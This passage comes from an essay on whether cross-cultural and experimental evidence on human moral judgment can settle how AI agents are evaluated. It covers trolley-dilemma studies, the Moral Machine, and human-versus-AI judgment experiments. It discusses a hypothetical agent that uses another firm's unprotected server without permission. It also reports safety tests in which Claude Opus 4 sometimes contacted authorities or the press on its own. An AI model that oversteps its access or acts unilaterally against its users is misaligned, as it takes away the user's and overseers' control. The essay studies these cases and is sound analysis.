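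The study did not measure how people resolve these conflicts, but Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies rank the seven differently. Some put family before the group, while others did the reverse. Some placed an overwhelming obligation on people to take revenge, while others cared more about keeping the peace. The economist Benjamin Enke, in *Market exposure and human morality*, also found differences of emphasis in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Trust, prosocial behaviour and universalist values, which extend moral concern to strangers, were more prominent in the folklore of groups that used money and traded with other communities.

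As far as anyone knows, every society forbids some killing, but societies differ on the exceptions. In an older cross-cultural dataset that Curry and colleagues cite, 90 of the 168 societies with data on vengeance by a victim's relatives regarded it as legitimate, and 38 of those 90 treated it as a moral duty. Killing a brother's murderer might therefore be a crime in one society and a duty in another. In their reply to Bloom, Curry and colleagues accept that harm has no fixed moral status. They expect people to condemn battery, approve of punishment and self-defence, and regard some of the harm done in war as neutral. That seems plausible, but people who agree on all of it can still disagree about whether a particular killing was murder or punishment.

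Societies also differ in how much they care about intention. In a 2016 study, the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues questioned 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale. Participants heard short stories about wrongs such as theft, in which a man might take someone else's bag on purpose or mistake it for his own. People in every society took intentions or circumstances into account, but to very different degrees. Intention made a large difference in Los Angeles and very little on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia judged poisoning a community's water supply about as bad as possible, even when it was an accident.

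When an AI agent causes harm by mistake, some evaluators will consider what it was trying to do before judging it, while others will look mainly at the damage. They may differ in this way even if they all accept the same rule and agree on the facts.

### Surveys of particular acts

Describing acts to people in several countries and asking for a verdict tests premise 1 more directly than any count of valued behaviours. The supplement to Curry and colleagues summarises one such survey, which the criminologist Graeme Newman published in 1976. People in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated the seriousness of a number of offences. According to the supplement, respondents across the six countries generally agreed on how far each act should be tolerated, how much punishment it deserved and how the acts ranked. However, the survey is now fifty years old and covered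 only offences.

A later survey, conducted by the Pew Research Center in 40 countries in 2013, found much less agreement on some moral questions. In the median country, 78% of respondents called it unacceptable for a married person to have an affair, while 14% said the same about contraception. Countries differed most on homosexuality, which about 98% of respondents in Ghana called unacceptable, compared with about 6% in Spain.

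A panel drawn only from Ghana would therefore have found it a clear case. A panel drawn only from Spain would also have found it clear, but with the opposite verdict, if people who said it wasn't a moral issue count as accepting it.

Much of what an AI agent does involves smaller matters, such as whether to joke in a letter to a client. In 2025 Kimmo Eriksson, Pontus Strimling and colleagues published a survey of 150 everyday norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies judged how appropriate various behaviours were in various situations. Societies that gave more weight to care and liberty than to purity were more permissive in general, especially about behaviour that people considered vulgar, but less permissive about behaviour that could have bad consequences for others. Over about twenty years, norms had mostly become more permissive, though people had become stricter about the most vulgar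 and inconsiderate behaviour.

These differences are probably less troubling than the ones over homosexuality, because someone who finds a joke out of place doesn't usually think it wicked. Still, an agent that writes to clients in several countries will run into them far more often than questions of life and death. A survey from twenty years ago may also no longer be reliable, even for the country where it took place.

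### The unprotected server

Respect for property has the best evidence of the seven rules, so premise 1 has a good chance of being true for it. Suppose a haulage company's AI agent has to plan the next day's deliveries by six in the morning, but runs out of computing power at three. It finds another firm's idle server, which has no password, runs the job there for two hours, and then deletes its files. The other firm loses a small amount of electricity and notices nothing.

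All the evaluators agree that one should respect other people's property, but they still have to decide whether the agent broke that rule. The codebook that Curry and colleagues used counts "using without permission" as a violation, and people whose cars were borrowed overnight without permission would probably agree. Another evaluator might say that idle computing time is more like the light from a neighbour's window, which passers-by may use without asking. More facts about the server won't settle the disagreement, because it is about what counts as property.

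Evaluators might also disagree about whether the agent had permission. A firm that puts a public website on a server invites strangers to use it, whereas someone who leaves a house unlocked does not invite them in. Asking the owner would show whether the firm meant to share the machine or forgot to set a password, but not what the agent was entitled to assume at three in the morning, which some evaluators will care about more.

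Evaluators' judgments may depend on whose server it was. The codebook describes respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a society could count as valuing property even if it tolerated theft from outsiders. Few people now would openly defend stealing from foreigners, but an evaluator may be less upset if the server belongs to a giant corporation on another continent than if it belongs to a local charity. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people tended to judge a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or a local authority had approved it. If the haulage company's manager had told the agent to use whatever machines it could find, some evaluators might blame the agent less.

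Intention becomes relevant if the agent mistook the server for one of its own company's machines. An evaluator in Los Angeles might then excuse the agent, while one on Yasawa might think the mistake changes very little.

Finally, the evaluators have to weigh the rule against the reasons for breaking it. If the lorries carry garden furniture, there is very little reason to break it, since the agent could have woken someone up or let the deliveries run late. Most evaluators would probably find its conduct unacceptable, and more would if it had guessed a password to get in. If the lorries carry insulin to hospitals that are about to run out, many of the same people would want the agent to use the server, but others would still object that a company can't use a stranger's machines without permission whenever its cargo is important enough.

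## Sacrificial dilemmas: the same ordering, different verdicts

Evaluators who disagree about the haulage company's agent may still agree about which acts are easier to accept (premise 2). Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can kill or harm one person to save several.

The best-known example is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 in an article about abortion. Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed it, and psychologists now mostly use three versions. In Switch, an empty railway car is rolling out of control towards five people, and a man can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, so diverting the car saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. In Footbridge, the man stands on a bridge over the track next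 to a very large person. If he pushes this person off, the body will slow the car and the five will live.

One person dies to save five in all three versions, but most people find Footbridge harder to accept than Switch. This seems to be because the death is a side effect in Switch and a means in Footbridge. The plan in Switch would work just as well if the side track were empty, but in Footbridge nothing would stop the car without the large person. Many moral traditions treat this difference as important. For example, someone may accept that bombing a weapons factory will kill civilians who live nearby, but reject bombing civilians to make their government surrender.

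The other feature is personal force. The man on the footbridge kills by pushing the victim with his own muscles, while the man at the switch only moves a lever. Loop falls between these cases. Nobody pushes anyone, but the victim's body stops the car, and many people find it hard to say whether the man intends the death or merely foresees it.

### Answers from 42 countries

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) is the largest comparison of the three cases. The researchers used the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do in an accident. From June 2017 the site also offered a "Classic" mode with the three trolley cases in random order. Visitors saw two pictures of the possible outcomes and answered the question "What should the man in blue do?" The researchers kept only people who had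 answered all three cases and were from countries with at least 200 such people, which left 70,000 participants.

In every one of the 42 countries, more people chose the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop, and more in Loop than in Footbridge. The country averages were 81%, 72% and 51%.

Willingness to sacrifice one person varied a great deal between countries. It was much higher in the United States than in China or Japan, as earlier studies had also found. But this comparison exaggerates the difference between East and West, because willingness in the United States was among the highest in the West, while willingness in China and Japan was among the lowest in the East. In Vietnam, more than 62% of participants would have pushed the large person. The average for Footbridge was so close to half that the majority must have favoured pushing in some countries and opposed it in others.

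Awad and colleagues linked countries' willingness to sacrifice to relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can leave old relationships and form new ones. In the 23 countries with data on this, higher mobility went with more willingness to sacrifice, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The links remained after the researchers controlled for wealth, religiosity and individualism. They were strongest among the Asian countries, although the published p-values imply there were only six.

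One possible explanation is that supporting the sacrifice makes a bad impression. In earlier experiments, people trusted someone less after learning that he would kill one person to save five. Where friends are hard to replace, people may keep such a view to themselves or never come to hold it. However, those experiments took place in Western societies with high mobility, so nobody had shown that the view makes a bad impression where friends are hard to replace.

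A smaller study gives the idea some indirect support. In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) asked English and Chinese participants how likely they were to act, and how many people out of 100 would find the action acceptable. Both groups rated their own likelihood of acting lower than the share of people they thought would accept it. The gap was larger among the Chinese participants, who were also less likely than the English participants to flip the switch. Jiang and Harvey concluded that the opinions of others had influenced the Chinese participants more.

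The 70,000 were also far from representative of their countries. About 20,000 filled in an optional survey, and of these 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. They leaned left and were not very religious. Acceptance of the sacrifice in cases like Footbridge has risen over recent decades and is highest among younger people, so the 51% is probably too high for the population as a whole. The skew may also hide some of the differences between countries, because young graduates who use the same website may have more in common with each other than with older people in their own countries.

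### How often two people would agree

Even with a shared ordering, evaluators can disagree a lot about each case. If a share p of them choose the sacrifice, two evaluators drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Case | Average share choosing the sacrifice | Chance that two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | 69% |
| Loop | 72% | 60% |
| Footbridge | 51% | 50% |

The last column is calculated from the study's averages, and Awad and colleagues did not calculate it themselves. Two people would agree about Footbridge about half the time, no more often than if each had tossed a coin. People from different countries can agree even less often. If 65% of people in one country would push and 35% in another, one person from each would agree only 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 45.5% of the time.

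The ordering also describes groups, and it could hold in all 42 countries even if many individuals did not follow it. But suppose everyone did follow it, so that nobody accepted Loop without Switch, or Footbridge without Loop. Only four of the eight possible combinations of verdicts would remain. On the average figures, 51% of people would accept all three sacrifices, 21% only Switch and Loop, 9% only Switch, and 19% none. Two random people would then give the same three verdicts only about 35% of the time (0.51² + 0.21² + 0.09² + 0.19²). 70% of people would give the same answer to Switch and Footbridge, so the well-known difference between the two cases would come from the other 30%.

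These calculations may overstate the disagreement about what is acceptable, because the website asked what the man should do and allowed only two answers. Forced choices tend to overstate such disagreement.

The wording of the question matters in other studies too. In one that Jiang and Harvey cite, an average of 85% of people across Switch and Footbridge said they would act, but only 65% thought acting was permissible. A survey of AI conduct therefore has to ask the question that evaluators will face, which is whether the action was acceptable.

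### Where the ordering weakens

The preference for Switch over Footbridge is one of the more reliable findings in moral psychology. Researchers had detected it in at least 30 countries before the large study. Loop's place in the ordering is less secure because the difference between Loop and Switch is small. Awad and colleagues report that in Many Labs 2, an international project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, people favoured Switch over Loop in 17 of 19 countries, but the difference was statistically significant in only 11. People in the other two countries slightly favoured Loop, but the samples there were tiny, with a median of 39 people per case, so this may well have been chance.

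Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested the two features separately in 45 countries. In one case, a switch drops the large person through the footbridge, so his death is a means of saving the others but no one pushes him. Participants rated how acceptable each action was from 1 to 9. The researchers compared three groups of countries, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern.

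Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three groups, by 0.6 to 1.1 points in the trolley cases. Using the death as a means also lowered ratings in all three. Both results held in a second set of dilemmas about a speedboat and people drowning at sea. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that the study found a preference for Switch over Footbridge in all 45 countries. But the study's main tests pooled the countries, so they are better evidence about the three groups than about each country.

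An earlier American study had found that personal force mattered more when the death was also a means. The evidence for this more specific pattern was weaker. Bago and colleagues found it clearly in Western countries, but their results were inconclusive in Eastern ones. In Southern countries it appeared only in the trolley cases, and only when the analysis included people who already knew such dilemmas.

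The result was inconclusive, so the pattern may still exist. The researchers started with 27,502 participants but excluded 80.6% of them from the main analysis, most often because they already knew the dilemmas. This left 323 people in the Eastern group for the relevant trolley test, instead of the planned 1,800. When the researchers included everyone, they found the pattern in the Eastern group's trolley answers, but still not in the speedboat ones. About 19% of the Eastern participants also found the material confusing, twice the Western rate.

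All these studies relied on people with internet access. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, instead interviewed Mayangna and Miskito farmers in a village of about 350 people in Nicaragua. They used the trolley cases and a version with a cattle stampede, in which a man could close a gate to divert the herd towards one person, or push someone into a gap in the fence to stop the herd.

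In the first round of interviews, 94% said they would divert the trolley and 78% said they would push the large man. With groups of only 32 people, this difference could have been due to chance. For the stampede, 94% said they would close the gate and 62% said they would push, a difference unlikely to be explained by chance. The usual ordering seemed to hold, though acceptance was very high.

A year later the researchers asked 120 villagers to rate the man's decision from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and the difference almost disappeared. Diverting the trolley scored 3.70 and pushing scored 3.64. For the stampede the scores were 3.68 and 3.44. Neither difference was significant. Winking and Koster still think the villagers probably share the aversion to pushing, since every comparison was in the expected direction. But the answers were not very stable. Among 47 people who took part twice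 in the first study, refusals to act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%.

The villagers' comments suggest why they accepted the sacrifice so readily. One said that five deaths would be a great burden on the community because "It's a lot of work to bury all of them." Another worried about the children who would lose their fathers. The village depends on shared labour, and many of the older men had fought in the wars of the 1980s.

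At the other extreme, in a study that Winking and Koster describe, the Yali of Papua, Indonesia, rarely chose to sacrifice one man. The researchers attributed this largely to fear that his relatives would take revenge. If that is right, a Yali man who leaves the switch alone may be trying to prevent further killing. He gives the same answer as someone who thinks killing is always wrong, but they would probably give different answers if the victim had no family.

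### Self-driving cars

The main part of the Moral Machine put similar choices to people about machines. In 2018 Awad and colleagues published nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. A self-driving car with failed brakes had to hit one group or another, and the groups differed in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally. Some were passengers, and some were pets. (Whether people hold a machine to the same standard as a human driver is a separate question.)

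People in most places preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The 130 countries the researchers compared fell into three broad clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included many Asian countries and parts of the Middle East, and the Southern cluster included Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one. The preference for saving humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster than in the other two.

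So people again mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in how strongly they held them, which matters when two preferences conflict. If a car can save either two pensioners or one child, everyone may agree that saving two lives is better than saving one and that a child's death is sadder than a pensioner's, but whom the car should save depends on how much weight each consideration gets.

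The website could measure people's choices only because its scenarios specified who was in the road and what would happen to them. A real car may be unable to determine whether a pedestrian is 60 or 75, or whether swerving will kill anyone, so its evaluators would have to decide how far to excuse decisions based on uncertain estimates.

### What the ordering is good for

Awad and colleagues argue that such a regular pattern probably comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. If so, people everywhere may think about harm in much the same way and differ mainly in how much of it they will accept for a good end. We then shouldn't expect to find a society that approves of pushing a man off a bridge but condemns diverting a trolley.

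Jiang and Harvey object that Awad and colleagues offer no supporting evidence for this explanation. Societies might instead have arrived at similar norms because they all have to control violence. The ordering could also have different causes in different places. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* points out that people might accept a sacrifice less often because they feel more reluctant to harm the victim or because they feel less drawn to saving the others, and the percentages would look the same in either case.

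A designer may not need to know the cause as long as the ordering holds. Suppose an AI agent operates the sluices on a flooding river. It can save five farms by opening a gate that sends the water onto a sixth, or by sinking an empty houseboat so that the hull plugs a gap in the bank. The loss of the sixth farm would be a side effect, whereas wrecking the houseboat would be a means. If the damage is about equal, the trolley results suggest that more people will accept opening the gate, and that this will be true in most countries. The agent should therefore open the gate if it has to do one or the other. (A comparison as close as the one between Switch and Loop would need a large and suitable sample behind it.)

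Applying results about deaths to a houseboat is a stretch, but Jiang and Harvey give some reason to think the pattern extends to lesser harms. When they replaced death with an injury that had no lasting consequences, people still preferred flipping the switch to pushing.

The owner of the sixth farm wants to know whether the agent was entitled to flood his land, and an evaluator has to answer yes or no. Knowing that sinking the houseboat would have been worse does not settle that question. The share of people who accept the act matters here, and that share varies between countries. Evaluators who think about harm in the same way can still give opposite verdicts if one would permit slightly more harm than flooding the farm and the other slightly less.

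The agent can't avoid the problem by doing only what the strictest evaluators accept. In Switch, the strictest evaluators want the man to leave the lever alone, but on average 81% of people said he should pull it. Some people would also criticize an agent that kept the gate shut and let five farms flood, possibly more than would criticize one that opened it.

### Cases built to divide people

Someone who thinks that judging AI is mostly easy can accept these results and reply that trolley cases were never meant to be typical. According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of research on moral judgment, psychologists designed such tests to contrast utilitarianism, which favours saving the most lives, with deontology, which gives more weight to duties and rights. Cases on which the two theories agree would not have served that purpose. *The outlandish, the realistic, and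 the real* calls the usual scenarios "fairly outlandish". Because trolley problems were chosen to bring out a conflict, people's answers to them probably overstate how often people disagree in general.

This objection is right about the contested share, since we can't infer from the split over Footbridge how many of an agent's actions are hard cases. But it also weakens the evidence for premise 2. If trolley cases are too strange for the disagreement to count, it is hard to see why the shared ordering should, since both come from the same 70,000 people answering the same questions.

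Sacrificial dilemmas may be less strange than they look. *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, points out that few people have faced the choice on the footbridge, but most know what it is like to be used, to be betrayed, or to have no good option. An agent that manages a clinic's diary might cancel one patient's long appointment to make room for five short ones. Nobody dies, but one person loses out so that five others benefit. The notes also caution that a case can be unfamiliar as a whole even when its parts are familiar, so we can't assume that people will judge the clinic case as they judge the trolley case.

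Some AI researchers have proposed dilemmas as benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing systems. LaCroix and Luccioni argue against this in *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics* (2025). The Moral Machine could supply a benchmark's questions, and a system could score points by choosing what most people chose. But the fact that people say they want a car to do something doesn't mean it ought to. With such a benchmark, a car maker could advertise its system as more ethical than a competitor's when it had only matched the opinions of visitors to a website.

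They also think dilemmas are unsuitable for a test. Philosophers use them to bring out conflicts between moral theories and between people's intuitions, so the cases are designed to have no right answer. Foot wrote about a trolley partly because her readers would have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys than about abortion, and using her example as an exam question ignores that purpose.

LaCroix and Luccioni have a more general objection, which would apply even to a test of easier cases. They argue that calling an answer correct assumes that moral facts exist and that we can know them, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Even if such facts exist, a deployed system will eventually meet situations that no test included. They suggest that researchers ask which values a system follows, and whose values they are, instead of asking whether the system is ethical.

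The objection about moral facts is weaker against a claim about agreement. Researchers don't have to decide whether moral facts exist to find out whether nearly all evaluators condemn an agent for deleting records to hide its mistake. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves allow that a benchmark could measure how well a system follows social conventions, as long as nobody mistakes this for ethics. They add that conventions vary widely, so the result would depend on who is surveyed.

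Their point about dilemmas is harder to answer. If a test scored systems by the average answer to Footbridge, a system that pushed the large man would pass and one that refused would fail, even though 49% of people would also refuse. In a country where slightly fewer people favoured pushing, the results would be reversed.

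## Whether people judge AI as they judge humans

Apart from the survey about self-driving cars, the evidence shows how people judge other people. Premise 3 is that these judgments carry over to AI. Suppose 97 of 100 evaluators accept it when a doctor bluntly tells a patient that he is dying. If only 3 accept the same words from a program, the case is still clear, but we would have predicted the wrong verdict from the evidence about doctors. If 55 accept them, a clear case has become a hard one. In a case where acceptance falls from 70 for a human to 60 for an AI, not much has changed, because the case was already hard.

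### A repairman, a robot and its engineers

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) presented one dilemma to 1,002 US adults. A mine train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall, killing all four. Someone beside the track can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner.

Each participant read one of four versions. In the first, a repairman stands at the switch. In the second, an advanced repair robot does. The third has the same robot but adds that the company's engineers programmed it. The fourth also has the programmed robot, but participants judged whether it was permissible for the engineers to program it to divert the train, and whether they should.

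| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, and the 5.6-point gap on the second question could easily be due to chance. Mentioning the engineers lowered acceptance of the robot's action by about ten points on both questions.

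Chen and Xie conclude that "human values" could mean three different targets for a developer: how a human should act in a given situation, how an AI should act in it, and how a designer should program an AI to act in it. They suggest two reasons why people might be stricter about the designer. A repairman makes one terrible decision in a few seconds, whereas engineers have time to think and are laying down a rule for every future train. Some people may also object to giving a machine such a decision at all. When participants explained their answers, 7.6% of those who read about the robot said mainly or partly that robots aren't moral agents, compared with 12.4% when the story mentioned its engineers. (A language model sorted the explanations, and Chen and Xie call this part exploratory.)

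The evidence that people hold designers to a separate standard is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The engineers scored about eight points below the repairman on both questions, with p-values of 0.050 and 0.058, close to the usual 0.05 threshold. On the question of what should happen, the evidence for a difference between the engineers and the robot was stronger (p = 0.001). All the participants were American, and the story did not say whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data. People may be more lenient if the robot was trained, because no engineer chooses each response.

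Every real AI system has makers, and some evaluators will consider them while others think only of the machine. Two people could therefore read the same log of an agent's actions and reach different verdicts.

However, the dilemma was hard even without any mention of the engineers. At 71.1% acceptance, two people drawn at random would agree about 59% of the time. Mentioning the engineers lowered acceptance to 61.8% and expected agreement to about 53%. Some participants also gave conflicting answers, with 89 of the 1,002 saying that diverting the train was impermissible but that it should happen.

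### Norms and blame

The mine train comes from a 2015 study by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, whose participants expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice the one miner. By 2025, after thirteen studies, Malle's group had concluded that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas but blame them differently, in particular blaming a human less than a robot for doing nothing. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) describes the earlier work in the same way. People probably blame the human less out of sympathy, since most can imagine standing at the switch and being unable to pull it.

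For premise 3, a difference in blame matters less than a difference in norms. Two evaluators can agree that the train should have been diverted but disagree about how harshly to criticise whoever failed to divert it. But people don't always separate the two questions, and a panel asked whether an agent "acted well" may well mix blame into its verdicts. Appearance could also affect the verdicts, because Malle and colleagues found in 2016 that people judged human-looking robots more as they judge humans.

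People also seem to rank the choices in sacrificial dilemmas in the usual order when a machine makes them. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which people judged pushing a person off a bridge to save five worse than doing nothing, whether a human or an AI made the decision. In another experiment, participants judged pushing worse than diverting a trolley.

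Differences between how people judge AI and humans are easier to find outside the standard trolley case. A 2023 study cited by Chen and Xie found that when the victim's death is the means of saving the others, more people say a robot should make the sacrifice than say a human should. In 2025 Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff found nearly the reverse for decisions about sharing scarce resources. Participants were more likely to want an AI than a human to choose fairness over the greatest total benefit. For example, a hospital with one machine and two patients could choose fairness by drawing lots, or total benefit by giving the machine to the patient who would gain slightly more. Kneer and Viehoff did not expect a similar difference in standard trolley cases, where most people already favour saving the larger number.

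*Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of eight experiments with 3,752 participants, also suggests that people don't simply want machines to save as many lives as possible. People judged a robot more favourably when it rescued one innocent accident victim than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident. A developer therefore can't predict what people will accept from a machine by adjusting all their judgments of humans in one direction, because the adjustment depends on the kind of case.

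All of these experiments used dilemmas, in which something of value is lost whatever the agent does. When people judge humans and machines differently in such cases, this only confirms that they are unsure about them. The experiments don't show whether a case that nearly everyone finds easy stays easy when an AI replaces the person in it.

### Cases that were clear to begin with

Dividing money comes closer to a clear case, because few people object to an equal split. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) used the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide £10 and the other must accept the decision. In the study, 576 people in the United Kingdom rated all eleven whole-pound splits as a person's decision. Another 577 rated the same splits as the decision of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to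 which the person had delegated the choice. Participants earned a bonus for picking the rating that most others in their group picked, so the ratings show what people believe the shared norm is, which may differ from their own view.

People rated the equal split as the most appropriate decision for both the person and the model. But they rated the model's decisions lower than the person's in eight of the eleven cases, from giving the other player nothing to giving £7. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model's rating was 0.196 points lower for the equal split and 0.209 lower for giving £4. It was only about 0.10 lower for giving nothing, perhaps because that rating had little room to fall.

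Whether the drop for the equal split made a clear case harder depends on how many people lowered their ratings and by how much. The scale had four ratings, from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate", spaced two thirds of a point apart. A drop of 0.196 could mean that about 29% of people moved one step, from "very appropriate" to "somewhat appropriate", in which case everyone would still accept the split. It could also mean that about 10% moved from the top of the scale to the bottom and would now object strongly to a model that divided the money fairly. The average is consistent with both, although the first seems more likely.

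Niszczota and Antoniou then asked 1,505 people in the United States about a game in which the second player can reject the first player's offer, leaving both with nothing. People found it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than the same offer from a person. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, this difference was largest for generous offers. If unfairness had caused the difference, it should have been largest for stingy offers. Some participants may have disliked having a machine make the offer. People judged a model's rejections about the same as a person's.

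Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, chose tasks in which the moral question is already settled. One of their examples is checking a clothing company's suppliers for forced labour. The AI decides only whether a supplier uses forced labour, not whether forced labour is wrong. Across five studies, people rated AI more favourably than humans in such roles because they thought a human might have an ulterior motive and an AI would not.

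This gives some support to premise 3, since it suggests that people don't become suspicious of a settled rule when a machine applies it. But participants were evaluating an AI in a role, not judging something it did. A better test would take an obvious wrong, such as deleting a customer's records to hide a mistake, and attribute it to a clerk in one version and to an AI agent in the other. Nearly everyone would probably condemn both, but none of these experiments shows that.

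### A hundred uses of AI

Kimmo Eriksson, who led the survey of everyday norms in 90 societies, also surveyed opinions of AI with Karlsson and other colleagues in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (2025). They recruited 589 adults in the United States, representative by sex, age and political affiliation. Each person rated 12 of 100 uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so each use received about 70 ratings.

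| Use or treatment of AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons | 1.31 |
| Letting it set criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 |
| Having a romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 |
| Letting it fly passenger planes with no pilot on board | 1.94 |
| Letting it make hiring decisions without human review | 2.73 |
| Letting it buy and sell stocks for you | 4.00 |
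| Predicting crimes in order to prevent them | 4.00 |
| Detecting fraud in financial transactions | 5.60 |
| Drafting emails and summarising meetings | 5.88 |
| Thanking an AI assistant | 6.01 |

The paper gives averages and no measure of spread, but an average near the end of a scale limits how much people can have disagreed. The nuclear decision averaged only 0.31 above the minimum rating, so no more than about 10% of people can have rated it 4 or higher, which is at least three points above the minimum. At least about nine in ten people therefore found this use unacceptable. For thanking an assistant, the same calculation shows only that at least about two thirds of people rated it above neutral, though the true share is probably much higher. The average of 4.00 for stock trading could mean that most people were indifferent or that they were deeply split.

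People seem to have disagreed a good deal over the list as a whole. Differences between the uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise.

Participants also ticked which of five qualities applied to each use: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability. Together these predicted 91.4% of the variation in the average ratings, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone. The higher figure could partly be because people who dislike a use tick every bad quality. To test this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of those who accepted a use and those who rejected it, and the qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation.

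People who disagreed about whether a use of AI was acceptable tended to agree about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) and which reduced accountability (0.66), but agreed much less about which were beneficial (0.20). If this holds more widely, evidence that a use helps people might settle some of these disagreements.

People can judge an AI very differently from a human doing the same task, as the pilotless plane shows. Hardly anyone thinks it wrong for a trained pilot to fly passengers to Madrid, yet at least two thirds of participants must have rated it unacceptable to let an AI do so alone. Their main worry was safety, and 93% called it risky. But other research suggests that better safety records wouldn't satisfy everyone. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies in which people generally did not want machines making moral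 decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, partly because machines lack a complete mind.

These ratings, though, concern people's decisions to use AI, not what the AI does. Someone who thinks that no program should set criminal sentences may still agree that a particular sentence was fair. That evaluator has to decide whether to judge the sentence or the use of a program to set it. If some panel members judge one and some the other, they will disagree about a sentence that they would all have accepted from a human judge.

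### Advice to millions and artificial company

For some things that AI systems do, there is no settled human norm to apply. If a woman asks a friend whether she should leave her husband and the friend says yes, people have a fair idea of what makes that advice good or bad. But a chatbot can give the same advice to everyone who describes a similar marriage, which no friend can do. Different friends make different mistakes, whereas a chatbot may repeat the same mistake in every household that consults it.

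An evaluator who reads one conversation may find the advice sensible, while another who reads a thousand may object that one company's product is pushing a whole country towards divorce. Both may know all the facts and still disagree about whether they are judging one answer or a policy of giving it. Chen and Xie suggest that people are stricter about standing rules than about single decisions, which would help explain the difference. Newspaper advice columns also reach many people, but each reader knows that the others are reading the same column.

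Eriksson and colleagues did not ask about scale directly. Their participants rated relying on AI to decide how to vote at 2.11 and following its relationship advice without consulting anyone else at 3.52. But these ratings may reflect worries about the individual user as much as about the effect on society.

Participants mostly rejected romance with AI, giving it an average rating of 2.11 even when the AI had no body and interacted only through voice or text. They were more accepting of AI emotional support during a crisis, which averaged 4.25. Of those who rated this support, 62% said that it benefited someone and 58% called it unnatural, so at least a fifth gave both answers.

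Even people who accept AI companions may disagree about how these programs should behave. For example, a companion program might tell a widower that it missed him while he was away. If a neighbour said this, it would be either true or a lie. Some evaluators will say that the program lied, because it had no feelings while he was gone. Others will compare the remark to a line in a play, since the widower knows that he is talking to a program. The human norm against deception doesn't settle the matter, because the word "deceive" is vague enough to allow both readings.

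### The agent that reports its user

The agent that reports its user's fraud to the authorities has closer human parallels, but they conflict. In Britain, an accountant who suspects a client of money laundering must report it and must not warn the client. A locksmith who sees suspicious papers on a customer's desk has no such duty, and most people would not expect a tool such as a filing cabinet to report anything. An evaluator's verdict may depend on which of these the agent seems to resemble.

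In May 2025, Anthropic published safety tests of its AI model Claude Opus 4. When the model had access to email, encountered evidence of serious wrongdoing and had been told to act boldly, it sometimes contacted the authorities or the press on its own initiative. In one staged case, the wrongdoing was falsified drug trial data. Anthropic said such reporting might be right in principle but could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. When an Anthropic researcher described the behaviour online, many software developers reacted angrily, and he deleted the post, saying people were taking it out of context.

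Anthropic took a firmer line in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It accepted that reporting severe misconduct without permission could in principle be justified once the model had tried everything else. But it wanted Claude to basically rule this out for now, because the model's judgment was not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society had no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. Better models might remove the first reason and new institutions might remove the last, but someone who thinks an assistant should never inform on its user would still object to such reporting.

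The closest evidence about the public is Eriksson and colleagues' survey, in which people readily accepted AI that detects fraud in financial transactions (5.60). They were less sure about AI that watches public spaces for crime (4.35) and mostly rejected relying on it to look for violations of social norms (3.42). Nyilasy and colleagues' participants likewise approved of AI that enforces settled rules. But in these examples an organisation assigned the AI to look for wrongdoing. A bank's customers expect the bank to check for fraud, whereas the user in the fraud case gave the agent his accounts so that it would help with his bookkeeping.

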